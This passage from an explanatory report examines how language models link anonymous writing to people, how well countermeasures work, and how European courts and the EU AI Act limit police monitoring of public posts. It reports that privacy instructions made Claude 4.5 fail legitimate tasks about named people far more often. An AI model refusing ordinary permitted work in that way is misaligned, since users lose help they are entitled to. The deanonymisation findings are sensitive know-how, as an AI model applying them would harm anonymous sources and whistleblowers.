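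| Remove the passages most likely to identify the person | 35% | 56% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34% | 57% |
| Tell the model to protect privacy | 22% | 58% |

Removing names, a standard precaution before organisations publish interviews, helped least. The swimmer named no people or schools, so this method would have left most of his clues in place. Adding false details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make the text less truthful, which a source or witness may be unable to accept.

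Privacy instructions had the best average result, but they offer no protection from an investigator or a stalker, who can leave them out. They are more useful for preventing a model from accidentally identifying people during other work. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved it during its search. Ko and colleagues found that privacy instructions nearly eliminated linking by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, but could also interfere with legitimate work. When users asked about a particular person, Claude 4.5's success at its assigned task fell from 99% to 45%.

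Authors can disguise their writing style more easily than the details of their lives. Zhang and Zhang had their agent explain which features identified an author and then rewrite the article to change them. The agent's F1 score for recognising a suspected author fell from 83% to 56%, close to guessing, while an ordinary paraphrase reduced it only to 76%. Such rewriting could help a whistleblower whose colleagues know how she writes, but it would not help if she described a meeting that only three people had attended.

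Platforms could limit bulk downloads and block automated collection, although Lermen and colleagues did not test these measures. They doubt that AI companies can reliably detect deanonymisation, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Users can reveal less and keep separate accounts for separate parts of their lives, but opening a new account gives them little protection if they keep writing about the same things. In the Reddit test with a gap of at least a year, the software still matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

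## European rulings and rules on collecting public data

Internet users can do little to stop software from linking their accounts, so their privacy depends largely on what the law lets police collect, keep and combine. Two international courts have set limits in Europe. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets EU law. Their main rulings do not concern software that routinely searches everyone's posts for threats, but the judges' reasoning suggests how they might decide such a case.

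### A peaceful protester's police file

John Catt, a peace campaigner from Brighton, was in his eighties when police began recording his attendance at demonstrations. From 2005 he took part in protests by Smash EDO, a group that wanted to close a local weapons factory. Some of these protests involved serious disorder. Police twice arrested Catt for obstructing the road, but no court convicted him of anything.

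In 2010, Catt asked the police what information they held about him. They disclosed 66 entries from a database of "domestic extremism". Most gave his name, address and date of birth and recorded that he was at an event. Thirteen had nothing to do with the factory, including one about a trade union conference. The police refused to delete the entries and gave no reason.

In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled for Catt, noting that the police had not claimed that the information had ever helped them, but the Supreme Court ruled for the police by four to one. Lord Sumption, who wrote the leading opinion, considered the intrusion minor because Catt had protested in public to attract attention. He added that police collect most intelligence indiscriminately and can judge its value only in hindsight.

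In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 8, but it considered collecting the data separately from keeping it. The court accepted that the police could collect the data because they had good reason to monitor a group known for violence, and Catt had repeatedly and publicly sided with that group.

Keeping the data was unjustified, for several reasons. The police had no maximum time limit for keeping it, only a minimum of six years followed by a review, and it was unclear whether they had carried out any meaningful reviews. They had also concluded that Catt was not a danger to anyone. The entries revealed his political opinions, which European law protects more strongly than most personal information. Catt's right to request deletion had achieved little, and the government later found four more records that the police had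 not disclosed.

The government also argued that finding and deleting every entry would be too much work. The judges replied that a state cannot build a database that is hard to edit and then use that difficulty as an excuse for keeping people's records. An agency buying monitoring software should therefore check before signing the contract that it can delete one person's records, including any copies the vendor holds.

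In a separate opinion, Judge Koskelo, joined by Judge Felici, went further than the judgment and argued that the underlying problem was the law itself, which let police store information for "policing purposes" without defining them. If the purpose can be almost anything, nobody can say whether a record is necessary for it. Koskelo also did not consider it decisive that the facts were already public.

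### A protester found through Telegram

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. While monitoring the internet, the metro's anti-extremism police found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. They saved screenshots and identified him within two days, although the posts did not name him. A week after the protest, they arrested him at a metro station. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

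Glukhin believed police had used facial recognition twice, first on the Telegram images and then on live metro cameras, but he could not prove it. Russian law did not require officers to record their use of the technology. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because the government had neither denied it nor offered another explanation for how quickly police identified him. Courts may therefore accept a monitored person's account when the state keeps no records.

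The judges unanimously found breaches of the rights to private life and free expression, and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages. They considered facial recognition particularly intrusive, especially on live cameras. The offence was minor, and nobody claimed he had endangered anyone. Russian law allowed the technology in connection with any offence. Using it in these circumstances did not meet a "pressing social need", the Court's test of necessity.

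The judges expressly limited their decision to Glukhin's case and did not ban facial recognition. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, likewise interprets the judgment to mean that the technology is highly intrusive but not incompatible with fundamental rights. The outcome might have been different if the police had been looking for someone who had planted a bomb.

### What the two judgments leave open

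Both judgments suggest that police interfere with private life when they store information about a person's public activities. If officers saved the swimmer's remark about burning down the town hall, they would need to justify keeping it, which they could probably do while they checked whether he meant it. *Catt* suggests that once they had visited him and found no danger, they would need a rule for eventually deleting the record, though the Court did not say how soon.

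*Catt* leaves open whether police may collect posts by people with no connection to a violent group. The judges accepted the collection largely because of Smash EDO's record of violence, and officers had gathered the information at particular protests, not by searching a whole population. The judges also did not decide whether British law was clear enough to permit the collection.

*Glukhin* came closer to this question, because the police had found the applicant through routine internet monitoring. The judges counted the saved screenshots as part of the interference with his private life, but based their finding on the facial recognition that followed. They did not decide whether the police could search Telegram for protests.

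Neither judgment covers posts that software scans and immediately discards. In *Glukhin*, the Court repeated its earlier view that watching a public place with a camera that records nothing does not in itself interfere with private life. A government could compare a program that scans posts without saving them to such a camera. The comparison is imperfect because a program can check millions of people's posts at once against a list of words and opinions.

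### The order to delete data at Europol

National police forces send Europol large datasets, such as the contents of seized computers, which can include information about many people who have done nothing wrong. Europol's rules allowed it to analyse data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, witnesses and victims, but it often had to search a dataset to find out who was in it.

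The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that checks how EU bodies handle personal data, began an inquiry into Europol in 2019 and reprimanded it in 2020. On January 3, 2022, the EDPS ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months and erase any it had not sorted by then. Europol had a year to do the same with the datasets it already held. The EDPS (2022) said that sorting had often taken years.

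Europol may need more than six months to sort very large datasets, but that does not justify having no deadline. The best argument for giving it more time is that such datasets can produce major results. Europol says investigators analysed more than 115 million conversations from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals, and that this led to 6,558 arrests. However, EncroChat was a much narrower target than the public's posts.

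EU legislators changed the law before the year was up. From June 28, 2022, new rules allowed Europol up to 18 months to sort a dataset, or three years in justified cases. Transitional provisions also let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process datasets they had already sent, as Wahl (2023) explains in *General Court*. The EDPS sued to annul these provisions because they legalised storage that it had ordered Europol to end. The EDPS describes them as a threat to its independence in Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*.

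The lower EU court refused to hear the case in 2023. Riehle (2025) reports in *AG* that an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought this was wrong. The Court of Justice nevertheless rejected the EDPS's appeal on November 17, 2026. It reasoned that the EDPS had to show that the law directly affected its own legal position, and had not done so. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, criticises the ruling but acknowledges that the judges did not decide whether the change was lawful or whether Europol's processing respects fundamental rights. Someone whose data Europol kept might still raise those questions, but would first have to find out that Europol had kept it.

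The EDPS is also examining newer allegations by journalists that Europol kept sensitive data, some of it about people never suspected of a crime, in systems with poor records of who had used them. Europol rejects the allegations as misleading. The inquiry has not established any new violation, according to *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026).

On June 24, 2026, the European Commission proposed doubling Europol's staff and widening its access to data, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*. The Commission argues that Europol must keep up with technology. The campaign group Statewatch, in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), says the proposal would let Europol collect data on people unconnected with any investigation to decide whether they were relevant. Bellaert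 (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, objects that it adds powers without fixing existing gaps in oversight. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve the proposal.

### Automated analysis in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has dealt more directly with what software adds to an intrusion. In 2008, it held that the state may generally read what anyone can read online, but that deliberately gathering such information, storing it and combining it with other data can interfere with a person's rights if this particularly endangers their privacy. In 2018, it ruled that cameras that compare number plates with a police list interfere with the rights of every driver they check, even if the system finds no match and immediately deletes the number. That reasoning could also apply to posts that software scans and discards,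 although people choose to post, while drivers are required to display a number plate.

On February 16, 2023, the court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to analyse their own databases automatically. Police in Hesse used a program based on software from the American company Palantir to connect previously separate records, which covered witnesses, victims and people who had reported crimes, as well as suspects.

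The judges held that such analysis is an intrusion in addition to the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about a person. The severity depends on which data the software uses and what it may do with them. Looking up one suspect's known addresses is a mild intrusion, while an open-ended search for suspicious patterns is much more serious, particularly if the software learns its own criteria and officers cannot follow how it reached a result.

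For the most intrusive analysis, police need specific signs of danger to something as important as a person's life or freedom. Legislators can set a lower threshold if they strictly limit the data and methods. The Hesse and Hamburg laws allowed broad analysis to prevent listed crimes without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

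The ruling concerned records that police already held, so it did not settle what they may do with public posts. But a program that combines a person's posts, contacts and police records also produces new knowledge, and the court's sliding scale would be a sensible way to judge it.

German governments have since tried to let police search the internet for faces. After a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen in August 2024, the government proposed letting federal police compare a suspect's photograph with pictures on the public internet. The lower house of parliament passed the bill in October 2024, but the upper house, which represents the states, rejected it. A companion law let the asylum office make similar comparisons to establish applicants' identities. In 2025, the next government's interior ministry drafted new police powers for face searches and automated data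 analysis.

Such a search could help to identify a murderer or a kidnapped child from a single picture. However, software can search the whole internet for a face in a reasonable time only if someone has already collected and indexed billions of pictures of other people. The database therefore has to include nearly everyone, even if police are looking for one suspect. EU law also limits who may build such a database.

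### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", which means that they are legal but subject to strict duties. These are the rules most relevant to monitoring:

| Police use of AI | Status |
|---|---|
| Building a face database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras | Prohibited |
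| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Prohibited |
| Guessing someone's politics or religion from their face or other biometric data | Prohibited |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Prohibited, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, stopping an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime |
| Searching recorded images for a person's face | High-risk, and usually needs approval by a judge or similar authority |
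| Profiling people while detecting or investigating crimes | High-risk |
| Searching posts with a fixed list of words | Probably outside the Act |
| Any system used only for national security | Outside the Act |

Europol warned police forces in 2024 that they would have to switch off any prohibited tools they already had. A live camera search for someone like Glukhin would be illegal in the EU, because failing to announce a one-person protest is not on the list of serious crimes.

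Most text monitoring is not prohibited. The ban on predicting crime does not apply when software supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban on inferring political opinions covers inferences from faces and voices, but not from written posts. Police who infer someone's politics from their comments must follow EU data protection law, which allows them to use such sensitive information only where strictly necessary. One of the permitted grounds is that the person has clearly made the information public, so police can use open posts more freely than private messages.

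The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover some text monitoring, but the boundary is unclear. If a classifier judges only whether a sentence contains a threat, its maker could argue that it does not profile anyone. Software that combines a person's posts to assess how dangerous they are almost certainly profiles that person. A simple keyword list probably does not count as AI under the Act, because people write all its rules. A crude search that flags thousands of harmless posts may therefore be subject to fewer duties under the Act than a more accurate model.

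The ban on face databases has a similar gap. It covers AI systems that create or expand a database by indiscriminately copying face images, but it is less clear whether it covers police who only search a database that a foreign company has already built. Canada's Privacy Commissioner faced much the same question about buying data that a vendor had collected unlawfully.

Makers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy, document how they work and design them so that humans can oversee them. Before using such a system, police must assess its effects on fundamental rights. These duties could produce much of the evidence that agencies now lack. Outsiders may not see it, though, because police register their systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public.

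Police do not have to meet most of these duties yet. The EU postponed them through a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in June 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The prohibitions in the table above |
| August 2, 2026 | Original start of the duties for high-risk police systems |
| December 2, 2027 | New start of those duties |
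| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for systems that public authorities were already using |

The delay gives companies and police time to prepare and standards bodies time to finish technical rules. It also lets a police force introduce a profiling tool in 2026 without meeting the duties for high-risk systems, and the force may have until 2030 to comply if it does not significantly change the tool.

### Two invented systems

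The four-question proportionality test still applies alongside the AI Act, and it covers keyword lists as much as language models.

A woman tells police that a colleague, whom she names, has said he will bring a gun to Friday's council meeting. A senior officer approves a search of his public accounts for seven days under a law that sets out when police may do this. Officers log what they view. They must delete everything within a month unless it is evidence of a crime.

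The national police permanently search every public post in the country for a list of violent words. Their only legal basis is a general duty to prevent crime. The software links each flagged account to a name where it can, and the police keep the results for five years.

| Question | Week-long search | Permanent search |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Yes, a specific law with limits | Doubtful, because the duty sets no limits on scale, purpose or storage |
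| Legitimate aim | Yes, preventing a shooting | Yes, preventing violence |
| Necessity | Probably, while the danger lasts | Not shown |
| Balance | Acceptable if officers ignore unrelated people | Fails |

The week-long search passes because a specific report makes it likely to be useful and a fixed end date limits the harm. It could still become unlawful if officers learned on Tuesday that the colleague was abroad and had no gun but continued without a new reason, or if they opened files on everyone who had liked his posts. The search only supplements simpler measures, such as speaking to him and guarding the meeting.

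The permanent search fails mainly on necessity and balance. Suppose people publish 5 million posts a day, 50 of which are real threats. If the software finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other posts, it will produce 45 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones a day. Under the five-year rule, the police would eventually hold more than 9 million records of harmless posts. Deleting false alarms within a day would cut this to about 5,000. Far fewer people would then have a lasting police record because of the software's mistakes, even though it would make just as many.

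### Could a permanent search pass?

A government could redesign the permanent search to answer most of these objections. A new law could limit it to explicit threats to kill. Software could immediately discard all other posts, and analysts could read flagged posts without seeing who wrote them. A judge would have to approve each request for an author's name. Police would delete false alarms within a day, and an independent body would publish the system's precision and recall each year.

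The case for this version is serious because most people's posts would never reach a human reviewer, and a single correct alert could save several lives. Waiting for the public to report threats is less intrusive, but it misses posts that no reader takes seriously enough to report. In *Catt*, the Court accepted that police may have to collect information before they can judge its value.

In a September 2026 opinion, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on a Belgian law that makes telecom companies keep records of people's communications and locations. According to the Court's summary, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he argued that a country could require companies to keep such data about everyone, under strict conditions, if technical barriers prevented anyone from combining the different kinds of data into a picture of a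 person's private life. By the same logic, a search that kept posts and names apart would be much less intrusive than one that joined them.

But the opinion is not binding, and Szpunar concluded that the Belgian law failed his test because it did not require genuine separation. Police searching for threats would also find his condition hard to meet. Telecom companies can keep different records apart throughout the storage period, but police must connect a post to its author to act on a threat. They would have to break the separation for every alert they took seriously, including many false ones.

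Legal limits that look strict can also be loose in practice. Digital rights campaigners Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet*, point out that Belgium's supposedly targeted rules on storing data by area cover almost the whole country. A police search limited to explicit threats to kill could similarly expand to include insults to officials or calls to block a road. Even if it did not, the search could discourage people from speaking freely.

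Most importantly, the government must show that the search is necessary. No police force has published evidence that such a system finds many serious threats that the public would not have reported anyway, and many attackers post no warning. Without that evidence, good safeguards reduce the intrusion but do not justify it. A government could first test the software on old public posts with the names removed, and compare the alerts with threats that police know were real. If the software found few unreported threats, there would be no case for running it on everyone.
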